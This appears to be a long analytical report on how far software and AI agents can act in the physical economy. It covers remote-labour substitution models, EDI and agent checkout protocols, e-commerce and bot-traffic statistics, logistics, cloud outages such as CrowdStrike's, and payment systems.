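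Ordinary jobs are less self-contained, though. For this reason, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on such tests wouldn't imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support this argument. The tasks required models to gather context as well as produce something, and the leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In a later round that included Claude Fable 5.2, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

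### What unlimited remote labour would add

Suppose AI could eventually do all remote work, cheaply and in any quantity. How much the economy would grow depends on how far extra remote work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Epoch AI modelled this with a standard production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, R is remote labour, N is non-remote labour and A is the general level of productivity. α is the initial share of remote work, which Epoch AI sets at 34%. The key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. Setting A, R and N to 1 makes today's output 1 as well.

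With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As R grows without limit, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times today's level. If half the displaced remote workers move to physical jobs, perhaps partly as ordered labour, the physical workforce grows from 66% to 83% of all workers. This raises N to 1.26 and the limit on output to about 1.9 times today's level. Because physical work limits output, increasing remote labour beyond a hundredfold adds almost nothing.

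With σ = 10 there is no such ceiling. The table shows what happens when nobody changes jobs:

| σ | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with unlimited remote labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | No limit |
| 10 | 31 | No limit |

Epoch AI takes a σ of 0.5 from estimates of how well other goods can replace food, and treats it as a pessimistic lower bound. It considers high values more likely and concludes that a tenfold larger economy "seems probable". One reason is that studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones suggest a σ of about 4 after correction for publication bias. But skilled work isn't the same as remote work. Surgeons and electricians are skilled and use their hands, while many call-centre workers need no degree and could work from home.

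The other main argument comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. Epoch AI argues that GDP should have fallen much further if remote and physical work were poor substitutes.

This argument rests on the assumption that a third of all workers really switched from physical tasks to remote ones. If they had, N in the model would have halved and R would have nearly doubled. Output would have fallen by 33% with σ = 0.5, but by only about 2% with σ = 10. The modest fall in GDP would then be strong evidence for a high σ.

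During the pandemic, people changed where they worked much more than what they did. An accountant who took a laptop home was still doing accounts, while nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff mostly kept going to work. We can therefore conclude that many office tasks were already suitable for remote work, but we learn little about whether more accounting could replace nursing.

Epoch AI acknowledges this alternative explanation but says it would barely change the conclusion, because a larger remote share would also mean a large gain from automation. The gain would be large, but far smaller than in the optimistic scenario. With σ = 0.5, automation can raise output by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α), where α is the remote share. Using the 46% of wages in home-capable jobs as α gives 1.9, and even McKinsey's two-thirds gives 3. A tenfold gain would require 90% of work to be remote.

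σ could also be below 0.5 in the short run, because some physical steps have no digital substitute. A water works with a thousand times as many purchasing clerks would still need someone to connect the hose. Given years to adjust, firms could redesign products and processes to need less physical work, which would raise σ. The pandemic was too short to show how far such redesign could go.

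## Buying, selling and shipping goods

Much of the office work that requires no physical work is placing orders, checking what has arrived and approving invoices. For decades, companies have handled some of this through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which their computers exchange orders, invoices and similar documents in standard formats. This lets the seller's software act on an order without anyone retyping it.

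### One order through EDI

*Supply Chain*, a guide from X12, the organisation that maintains the main American EDI standard, describes the usual sequence of messages. Suppose a supermarket chain wants 200 cases of orange juice.

| Message | X12 number | What it does | When a person may step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 850 | The chain orders 200 cases at an agreed price and date | The chain wants a buyer to approve the order |
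| Acknowledgement | 855 | The juice maker accepts, or offers 180 cases instead | The companies discuss the change by phone or email |
| Ship notice | 856 | The maker lists what is on each pallet | The supplier is new, or the delivery doesn't match the notice |
| Invoice | 810 | The maker asks for payment for 180 cases | The invoice doesn't match the order |

People do a lot of work before the first message. The two companies usually discuss the products in person or by email, and the juice maker then sends the agreed details to the chain's database. Each product gets a unique number, because software handles a number more easily than a description such as "100% Orange Juice".

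When the order arrives, the maker's computer sends back a receipt, which confirms only that the message arrived in a usable form. The maker's order system sends the acknowledgement later, and this can accept the order or change it. X12 also has messages for changing an order after that, but some companies haven't set them up and use the telephone, fax or email instead. Someone then has to type the change into the system, and if they forget, the wrong quantity may arrive.

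The ship notice connects the messages to the physical goods. As the maker puts the shipment together, it records in the notice which cases are on which pallet. The chain's warehouse scans the pallets' barcodes on arrival, and its software matches them to the order. With a new supplier, staff check nearly every case against the notice. Once the supplier has a history of accurate notices, the software can mark the order complete without anyone counting the cases, and workers only have to move the pallets into storage.

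Finally, the chain's software compares the invoice with the order and schedules the payment if they match. Some companies trust their suppliers' ship notices enough to do without a separate invoice.

If everything matches, nobody at either company needs to handle the paperwork. It is hard to say how often this happens, because official statistics count only the value of electronic orders. Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?* advises companies to measure their own "exception rate", roughly the share of orders that someone has to sort out.

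### Checkouts for people and for AI agents

A stranger's program can't send the juice maker an EDI order, because EDI is for companies that already have a contract, agreed prices and a connection between their systems. In an online shop, by contrast, anyone with a payment card can find a product, see its price, enter an address and buy it. But the shop designed its pages for people, and a program that relies on them can fail if the layout changes.

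In 2025 and 2026 several companies published checkout protocols that let AI agents buy things without going through a web page. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. The shop supplies a product list that software can read.
2. The agent asks the shop's server to open a checkout, and the server returns the total with tax and delivery.
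3. The user approves the purchase.
4. The agent sends a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount.
5. The shop accepts or refuses the order, then ships it as it would any other.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol the same month. It uses digitally signed statements to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. In January 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which also covers finding products. Google developed it with Shopify and retailers including Walmart.

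Like EDI, these protocols use fixed messages, but the buyer needs no earlier relationship with the shop. They also have to handle finding and comparing products. Net Solutions points out that an EDI order usually names a product both sides already know, whereas an AI buyer may start from a vague need. Net Solutions builds online shops, so it has an interest in making EDI look dated, but the distinction is sound. Even with an excellent EDI system, the juice maker could be invisible to an agent looking for a new supplier.

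Early use of the protocols was modest. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first service built on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, began with Etsy's US sellers and later added some other shops. Walmart reported that people bought products inside ChatGPT only about a third as often as when they clicked through to its own site. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and let shops use their own checkouts. The purchases themselves worked, so this is better evidence of what shoppers liked than of what software could reach. Official US retail statistics don't separate purchases by agents from purchases by people, so we can't tell from them how common agent purchases have become.

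### How much trade is electronic

Online sales made up 17.1% of US retail sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), published in August. The share was 17.9% in the third quarter, according to *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), which takes the figure from the bureau's November 19 release.

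Much of this apparent jump seems to come from a revision. The third-quarter figures imply total retail sales of about $1,940 billion, less than the $1,987 billion that the bureau estimated in August for the second quarter. It is safer to compare the same quarter in two years, using figures from one release. On that basis, the share rose from 16.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 17.2% a year later, before seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). Even with this slow rise, online shops took almost a third of the year's growth in retail spending, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

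Shoppers bought much more online when the pandemic forced them to. The online share of U.S. retail sales rose from 11.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 16.3% in the second, according to the Census Bureau's seasonally adjusted series as of May 2026. It fell to 14.2% by spring 2022 and didn't pass its pandemic peak until the third quarter of 2025. Retailers' websites could presumably have taken more orders during those years, but many customers preferred to go back to the shops.

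Trade between businesses is far more electronic than retail:

| Year | Manufacturing shipments | Wholesale sales | Retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 67.8% | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| 2023 | 67.6% | 35.9% | 15.4% |

The figures for 2000 come from ACHR News (2002) and those for 2019 from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats 2019* (2021). Net Solutions quotes the 2023 figures from the Census Bureau's table AIES00ECOM. The 2023 retail figure fits the bureau's quarterly estimates of 15.0% to 15.5% for that year. The wholesale figures for 2019 and 2023 include manufacturers' own sales branches, which the 2000 figure probably leaves out. Without those branches, the 2023 wholesale share is 32.0%.

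Manufacturing's electronic share grew almost entirely before 2018, when it reached 67.3%, and has been flat since. Carmakers are a good example of why the growth started so early. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* explains that assembly plants keep few parts in stock and use EDI to order more just as they need them. EDI suits these plants well because they repeatedly buy the same parts from the same suppliers. In 2023, makers of transport equipment had the highest electronic share of any manufacturing group, at 80.7%.

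US manufacturers' electronic shipments were worth about $3.9 trillion in 2019, nearly seven times retailers' online sales. But services, the largest of the four sectors the Census Bureau covers, earned only 7.6% of their revenue electronically that year. The electronic share across all four sectors was 23.4% in 2018, though the totals behind it count some goods more than once.

### What the statistics count as electronic

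The Census Bureau counts a sale as e-commerce if the buyer places the order, or the two sides negotiate the price and terms, over the internet, email, an EDI network, a private network or a similar system. For 2023, it asked manufacturers to include shipments to other US plants of their own company, which no outside buyer could have ordered (*E-Commerce Questions for Legacy Annual Surveys and the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*). The 67.6% therefore doesn't mean that any program could place two-thirds of US factory orders.

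The same question asks about goods "ordered or whose movement was controlled or coordinated electronically". Taken literally, that wording would include goods that a customer ordered by phone and the seller tracked by computer, but the accompanying definition mentions only electronic orders and negotiations.

The definition therefore covers very different kinds of reach. An EDI order may need no human work at either end, but only an established customer can send one. Almost any program can send an email, but a clerk may have to read it and type in the order. A public web shop is both open to new customers and largely automatic. The last official US figures that separate these channels are from 2000, when EDI carried 88% of wholesalers' electronic sales, according to Net Solutions.

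The Census Bureau's estimates of electronic sales and shipments are fairly rough. In 2019, the data companies reported covered only about 55% of manufacturers' electronic shipments and 52% of wholesalers' electronic sales. The bureau estimated the rest using data from similar businesses.

#### The European Union and Britain

European statistics use a stricter definition and still separate EDI from web sales. Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024) counts only orders placed through methods designed for ordering, which excludes ordinary email. Calviño's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* (2026) reports that EU companies with at least ten workers made 19.5% of their turnover from electronic sales in 2024, 11.1% through EDI-type messages and 8.4% through websites and apps. In 2022, EDI's share was 11.2% and the web's was 6.7%, so all the growth in electronic sales as a share of turnover came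 from the web.

About 6% of EU companies sold through electronic data interchange (EDI) in 2024, compared with about 21% that sold through websites or apps. EDI sales still brought in more money than website and app sales because EDI's users are mainly large companies.

The definition probably explains most of the gap between American and European manufacturers' electronic sales. In 2022 EU manufacturers made 17.2% of their turnover through EDI-type messages and less than 11.1% through the web, so their electronic share was under 29%, less than half the American share. Retailers were much closer, making 11.1% of their turnover on the web in the EU that year and about 14.4% in the US. With retailers so similar, American manufacturers are unlikely to be that far ahead of European ones.

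In Britain, sales through electronic data interchange (EDI) and sales through websites were almost equal in 2019, at £334.0 billion and £334.9 billion. Web sales had more than tripled in ten years, while EDI sales had grown by about a quarter.

The European figures give the best idea of how much a stranger's program could buy. In 2024 the upper limit was about 8.4% of turnover for companies that don't already have an EDI connection. The true share was lower, because many business websites require an account. Web sales to consumers, generally the most open kind, were 3.1% of turnover in 2022. These figures measure existing sales, though, and a company that sells mostly by EDI or phone may also have a web shop that few customers use.

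### Freight bookings and trade documents

Software can also arrange to ship the juice. Under the X12 standard, the maker's computer can offer a load to a trucking company, whose computer accepts or declines it and later reports where the truck is. Smaller companies can book through a freight broker's website. Either way, the booking orders labour, because a driver has to bring the truck.

International shipments need more documents, and some are much easier to make electronic than others. An air waybill is a receipt for the cargo and a contract to carry it. Extra copies of it do no harm, so an electronic record can replace the paper fairly easily. Airlines made the electronic version the default in 2019, and it now covers most air cargo on routes where the law allows it.

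A traditional bill of lading, used at sea, can also serve as a claim to the goods. Whoever holds the original can collect the cargo, and traders and banks may transfer it while the ship is on its way. An electronic version therefore has to be held by only one party at a time, and every country involved has to accept it as equal to paper. According to the Digital Container Shipping Association, carriers issued only about 1.2% of bills of lading electronically in 2021. Use has grown since, and the association's members, which include most of the largest container lines, have promised to reach 100% by 2030. Until then, even if software has bought, booked and tracked a cargo, the buyer may still have to wait for a courier to deliver the paper bill before collecting it.

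Customs filing is more automated. In the United States, importers and their brokers send declarations to a government computer system, which assesses each shipment's risk and can release it without an officer opening it. Officers still scan or unpack some containers, and electronic filing can't replace these inspections.

### Warehouses, ports and the last mile

Robots now do much of the carrying in warehouses. In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers, who pick out the items. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed more than a million robots. It has also built a robot arm with a sense of touch, called Vulcan, which it says can handle about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses. When Vulcan can't move an item, it can signal for a person to take over. People also unload many of the trailers and clear jams.

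A program that orders a book from Amazon sets some of these robots moving, but it can't choose which robot goes where, just as it can't reroute a FedEx plane.

Ports have used automation for longer. Rotterdam opened a terminal in 1993 where driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and automatic stacking cranes. At some newer terminals, operators steer the quay cranes from a control room. Workers usually still have to go aboard to attach and remove the rods and locks that hold containers in place. This is a small part of the work, but cranes can't unload those containers until somebody has released them.

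The last stretch of delivery depends most on people. A driver has to find the door, deal with stairs and dogs, and leave the parcel somewhere sensible. Drones can deliver small packages in some places. The largest operator, Zipline, had made about two million deliveries by January 2026, after roughly a decade in business. Americans alone receive more than 20 billion parcels a year, so drones still carry a tiny share.

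Similarly, software can order the supermarket's juice, book the truck and direct the warehouse, but a driver delivers the pallets and shop workers usually put the cartons on the shelf.

### Hiring people through software

A company without its own drivers or machines can order physical work from someone else, and delivery is the most developed market for this. DoorDash and Uber both offer APIs that let a shop's software get a price for a delivery between two addresses, request a courier and track the trip. DoorDash reported about 2.6 billion completed orders in 2024, or roughly seven million a day. Most came from people using its app, but they show that the system can reliably fulfill electronic requests for physical work.

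Manufacturing works in a similar way for some parts. At Xometry or Protolabs, a customer uploads a 3D design and chooses a material, and for many designs software returns a price almost at once. Workers then set up the machines that cut, mould or print the part, and check the results. This suits a metal bracket much better than a complete product, which may need many suppliers and someone to assemble the parts.

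Remotely run laboratories do the same for experiments. At Emerald Cloud Lab in California, a scientist writes the experiment as a series of computer commands, and instruments carry it out with help from staff on site. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a study in which GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions, and the model used the data from each round to design the next. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. The work suited automation unusually well because the reactions were small, similar and quick to measure.

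Services such as RentAHuman promise a broader range of work, since an agent can describe almost any job in ordinary language, but the site's sign-ups and job ads don't show how many jobs people have completed. Even if workers had finished all of the roughly 11,000 jobs advertised there in February 2026, the total would only match the number of orders DoorDash completes in a little over two minutes.

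General-purpose hiring also makes it harder to check the work. A courier company can confirm a delivery with the driver's location and a photo of the parcel. An agent that pays someone to inspect a roof gets photos too, but may be unable to tell whether the person missed a crack or photographed the wrong roof.

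## Communication and cloud services

Programs can easily send emails and text messages and make phone calls through APIs sold by companies such as Twilio and Amazon's cloud business. An agent that pays someone to inspect a roof can use these services to tell them which roof to inspect. A text within the United States costs about one cent.

### From a request to a ringing phone

To send an email, a program gives the provider the recipient's address, the text and a secret key that identifies its account. Several things then happen:

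1. The provider checks the key and puts the message in a queue.
2. It looks up which server receives mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign).
3. It passes the message to that server.
4. The receiving server checks that the sender's domain has authorised the provider, then puts the message in the inbox or the junk folder, or refuses it.

The program usually gets its reply after the first step, so "accepted" means only that the provider will try.

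A text goes from the provider to a mobile carrier, which finds where the phone is connected and sends the message through a nearby mast. If the phone is off, the carrier keeps the text and tries again later. The provider can often report that the text reached the phone, but not that anyone read it.

A program can make a phone call by sending a provider a number and a script. The provider dials the number, and a synthetic voice speaks when someone answers. The provider sends the person's words or key presses back to the program, which determines what happens next. If the program uses an AI model to respond, the call can be an ordinary conversation.

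These interfaces belong to the account-holder class, and the networks restrict how the accounts can be used. US carriers require businesses to register before texting from ordinary ten-digit numbers. Gmail requires anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to prove which domain the mail comes from. The US communications regulator ruled in 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's prior consent, as other robocalls do.

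### Getting people to act

A message can extend software's reach to anything the recipient is willing and able to do. The controller at an unattended waterworks can't replace a broken pump, but its alarm can phone the standby operator, who drives over and replaces it. The operator comes as part of the job, so this isn't ordered labour.

Messages from software change what people physically do, at least when they already meant to do it. In a Cochrane review of reminders for medical appointments, Gurol-Urganci and colleagues (2013) found that 78.6% of patients who got a text reminder attended, compared with 67.8% of those who got no reminder. Messages from strangers making unwelcome requests would presumably be much less effective.

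A low response rate can be enough when any one of the recipients could do the task. Suppose a hospital texts 500 nurses to find one who can cover a shift, and each has an independent 1% chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the texts cost about five dollars. Texting more people doesn't help when the task requires a specific person, such as the only engineer with the key to a pump room.

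### How much web traffic is automated

The available figures come from companies that carry or filter web traffic, and they use different bases:

| What the company counted | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | Dynamic requests that Cloudflare handled, 2024 report | 57% |
| Automated requests | All requests that Cloudflare handled, third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% |
| Automated requests | Requests for web content that Cloudflare handled, June 2026 | 57.5% |
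| Automated traffic | Traffic that Thales observed, 2025 | 53% |

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks. It handled an average of over 81 million requests a second in 2025, for millions of customers' sites, according to Cloudflare (2025). This is a very large sample of the web, but it includes only Cloudflare's customers.

The 57% API figure comes from Cloudflare's *2024 API Security & Management Report* (2024). Cloudflare (2024) announced it as "the majority of Internet traffic", which overstates it. The figure is a share of dynamic requests, whose answers depend on details such as the user or the time, so it leaves out stored images and most video. In the live chart it added to its statistics site in May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counts a successful request as API traffic if the reply is in JSON or XML, two formats meant for programs. Many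 of those requests start with a person, such as someone checking a bus timetable in a phone app, which usually fetches it through an API. The figure therefore shows how common interfaces for programs are, but not how many of them outside programs may use.

Bots (automated visitors) make 35.5% of all requests in Cloudflare's data, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gives a figure of 57.5%, which appears to count only requests for web pages, the narrower base described in Cloudflare's *Traffic Worldwide*. The two figures differ mainly because people's browsers make many more requests per page than bots do. When a person opens a news story, the browser also fetches dozens of pictures and scripts, while a bot may take only the text.

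Bots already made more page requests than people in 2025, according to Cloudflare's own data. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made 43.5% of requests that year. AI bots made 4.2%, or 8.7% with Google's crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training. Older kinds of bot made most of the automated requests. These data contradict Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026), which presented Prince's figure as the first time machines had made most requests and attributed it to AI agents.

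Thales, which owns the security firm Imperva, measures traffic on the sites and applications it protects. Its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) classes 40% of that traffic as bad bots and 13% as harmless ones. Bots probably concentrate on the login and checkout pages that Thales' customers pay to defend, so their share of traffic on the web as a whole is likely lower. In Thales' series, the total bot share fell from 46% in 2015 to 37% in 2019 before rising to 53%.

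Thales and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots, so they gain from these numbers. Cloudflare is also preparing a service that lets site owners charge for any page or API, according to its *Bot vs. Human*.

Thales found that crawlers gathering training data produced 85% of the AI bot traffic it could identify, and programs acting on a user's request produced the other 15%. In Cloudflare's data, the share of crawler requests that ended in a refusal or a similar error rose from 14.4% to 37.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of those errors were for missing pages, but such a large rise suggests that many site owners are blocking programs from their public pages.

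### Controlling computers from a distance

Cloud computing gives software much stronger reach than a web page does, because it lets a program control whole computers. For example, a program can ask Amazon's cloud for a new server in Frankfurt. The server is a virtual machine, meaning a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. To create it, Amazon's control system checks that the account has permission, finds a physical machine in Frankfurt with spare capacity, reserves part of its processor and memory, copies over an operating system and assigns a network address. The server is usually ready within about a minute. A similar request could create a thousand servers in Tokyo or delete them all.

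New cloud customers can rent only a few machines until the provider raises their quota. When a data center is full, customers can't rent more servers there until someone installs more hardware, which takes months if the building needs more power.

Deletion is one of the riskiest commands a cloud system can carry out. In 2023, Google staff setting up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, left one field blank in an internal tool. The tool set a one-year term by default, and when the term ended in May 2024, the system automatically deleted the private cloud. More than half a million members couldn't use their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered because it had backups, including some with another provider.

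It's hard to say how much business computing runs in the cloud. About 45% of EU companies with at least ten workers bought cloud services in 2023, according to Eurostat, but a company that rents only email counts the same as one that rents everything. In Flexera's surveys, IT staff have reported that about half of their companies' workloads (programs and the computing they need) run in public clouds. Most of these respondents work at companies that already use the cloud, and Flexera sells tools for managing cloud costs.

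Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, measures the capacity of data centres instead. In early 2025 it estimated that companies' own data centres held 34% of the world's capacity, down from 56% in 2018. The giant operators, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 44%, and other firms that rent out data-centre space held the rest. The 44% includes computers that run Google's search engine and Meta's social networks, so the part that businesses rent is smaller. My best estimate from these figures is that a third to a half of business computing runs in the cloud, but this is very uncertain.

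The market for cloud infrastructure is concentrated. Synergy estimated that Amazon received 29% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These figures exclude finished programs that run in the cloud, such as Microsoft's email service.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Outages are natural experiments on how much depends on software, because they remove it from some organisations and not others. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows and receives frequent updates over the internet. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update. The update made the program look for a 21st input when it had only 20, so the program read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed.

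CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, which is less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was greater than the number of devices would suggest. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and some hospitals postponed all non-urgent operations.

Southwest Airlines said the update didn't affect its operations. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its planes still worked, but its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the changes, so Delta struggled to tell pilots and cabin staff where to go.

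Recovery took a lot of manual work because a crashed machine often couldn't stay running long enough to download the corrected file. A person had to start it in a special mode, delete the bad file and sometimes type in a 48-digit key to unlock the disk. Delta's chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Virtual machines in the cloud were easier to repair, because an administrator could attach the crashed machine's disk to a working machine and delete the file. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online after ten days.

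### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's outage began late on October 19, 2025, US Pacific time, in its northern Virginia region. An automated system maintains the records other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database that many Amazon services use. One copy of the system was running late and overwrote a new record with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old record as out of date, so programs couldn't find DynamoDB even though it was still there.

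Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for about 14 hours. The fault disrupted more than 140 of Amazon's own cloud services. Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received over 17 million reports about more than 3,500 companies, though this figure doesn't show how many machines were affected.

The physical effects were milder than in 2024. Some workers in Amazon's warehouses waited in break rooms while the systems that assign their tasks were down, and some internet-connected beds got stuck in position. Recovery was also different. Amazon's staff had to step in because the automation couldn't repair itself, but they could fix it by typing commands, and customers didn't have to send anyone to a data centre.

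### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures between November 11 and 17, 2026, affected both offices and airports. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the stated causes:

- **November 11:** a hidden defect in an earlier network fix disrupted Microsoft's email and other office services worldwide.
- **November 13:** a fault in the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded flights nationwide.
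- **November 16:** a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, and a separate system failure delayed United Airlines' departures.
- **November 17:** an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store and music service, a technical fault caused sign-in problems at Marriott, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

The government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

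The grounding had by far the largest physical effect. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This overwhelmed the FAA's old equipment, though Cloudflare's network handles several hundred thousand times as many requests. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and resumed them at 8:15. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

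L3Harris, the network's contractor, blamed two incompatible types of router (Funk, *FAA leader to face Congress*, 2026). It added that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The head of the FAA instead blamed a bad installation of a new router and a flaw in a fibre line (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). L3Harris was deploying new routers, so it has a reason to prefer its own explanation. It stabilised the network by blocking the two sites that were sending the extra traffic.

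### Stopping an activity and directing it

The flood of data kept thousands of planes from leaving, but it couldn't have controlled where any of them flew. The stop itself was a human decision, which the FAA says it made "out of an abundance of caution" while some radar and radio still worked. About 3,500 aircraft were already flying, and all landed safely because controllers and pilots could still do their jobs.

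An outage shows what happens to an activity when its software is unavailable, but not whether software can direct the activity. Showing that would require changing an instruction and seeing the result change. For example, a hospital may postpone an operation because its records system is down, but no command to that system can perform the operation.

Outages can also make software look less important than it is. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airport staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand so passengers could still board, but software normally assigns the seats at those airports.

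CrowdStrike's update showed that one company could change millions of computers it didn't own. Its customers had given it that access so that it could respond to new threats within minutes. The update crashed the computers, and CrowdStrike often couldn't use the same access to get them running again.

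## Payments, banking and trading

Most money is a record in a bank's database, so software can usually make a payment by lowering one balance and raising another. The payment system determines how long this takes, who can stop it and whether the payer can get the money back. A payment is settled once the banks have paid each other, and it is final once nobody can take it back without the recipient's agreement. It may become final before or after it settles.

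### Three ways to pay the same bill

If the water works is in the United States and owes its supplier $4,000 for hypochlorite, it would probably pay through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves payments in batches. Its accounting software sends the bank a file listing the day's payments. The bank passes this file and those of other customers to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or a company owned by large banks. The operator sorts the payments by receiving bank, and the banks settle the totals through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, usually on the next business day. A same-day service carried only about 4% of the value of the network's payments in 2025, based on the totals in PYMNTS's *ACH B2B Volume Hits 8.1 Billion Payments*.

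People can review a batch payment before the bank sends it. The works may require a second employee to approve the file, and bank staff may check a file that exceeds the customer's usual limit. After settlement, the works has five banking days to reverse the payment, and can do so only for mistakes such as a wrong amount or a duplicate. Even then, the supplier may already have spent the money. Consumers have more protection when a company withdraws money from their accounts, and have about 60 days to report a withdrawal they didn't authorise.

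If the works pays by card, the supplier's system sends the card details to the supplier's bank. The card network forwards the request to the bank that issued the card, whose software checks the credit limit and the risk of fraud. Approval takes a second or two but only reserves the money. The supplier submits the final amount later, and the banks usually settle within a couple of business days. The cardholder can still dispute the payment, often for up to 120 days, and bank staff may then have to weigh the evidence. Card payments are therefore the easiest of the three methods to reverse, which is useful when buying from strangers. The checkout protocols for AI agents have mostly relied on cards, so their users keep this protection.

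Instant payment systems complete a payment while both sides wait. With Pix, which Brazil's central bank launched in 2020, the payer enters the recipient's phone number or another identifier. The payer's bank checks the balance, the central bank's system moves the money between the two banks' accounts, and the recipient's balance goes up, normally within ten seconds and at any hour. The payment is then settled and final. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) looks much the same to its users, but the banks settle their net totals in batches during the day, so a shopkeeper has the money before the banks have paid each other.

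No person could review each instant payment in ten seconds, so software has to decide which ones to stop. In Brazil, a receiving bank can block a suspicious payment to an individual for up to 72 hours while it investigates. A fraud victim has 80 days to ask for the money back, but this works only if some of it is still in an account the banks can trace.

India's instant payment system, UPI, carried about 21.6 billion payments in December 2025, worth about 28 trillion rupees, or roughly $14 each. Brazil's Pix carried more than 63 billion in all of 2024. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments for no more than the price of an ordinary transfer. Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank (ECB) Releases Insights on Euro Area’s Economic Outlook* (2026) puts instant transfers at 23% of the volume in the area's retail payment systems in the first half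 of 2025. That is probably a share of credit transfers alone, because 23% of all 55.7 billion payments in those systems would equal about three-quarters of all credit transfers in the euro area. US banks can choose whether to join an instant payment system.

### How much money moves electronically

US consumers, businesses and governments made 236.6 billion noncash payments worth $140 trillion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*.

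| Method | Share of number | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 79% | 8% | $61 |
| ACH transfers | 17% | 74% | $2,622 |
| Checks | 4% | 17% | $2,653 |

ACH handles 16.8% of payments by number but about 74% by value (16.8% × $2,622 / $592), because its average payment is $2,622, compared with $592 across all methods. It carries wages, mortgage payments and business bills, while people use cards for groceries and coffee. In India, UPI handled about 85% of digital payments by number in the first half of 2025 but only about 9% by value, because banks and companies send large sums through other systems.

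The gap is therefore between bank transfers and everything else. If cards also count as electronic, the electronic share of US noncash payments is lower by value (83%) than by number (96%), because the average check is as large as the average ACH transfer.

The Federal Reserve's study leaves out wire transfers, which settle one at a time and are mostly very large. The Fed's wire service carried more than $1,100 trillion in 2024, about eight times the value of all the payments in the table. Including those transfers would raise the electronic share by value to about 98%. But banks send many of them to lend to each other or pay for securities, so the higher figure is a poor guide to ordinary purchases.

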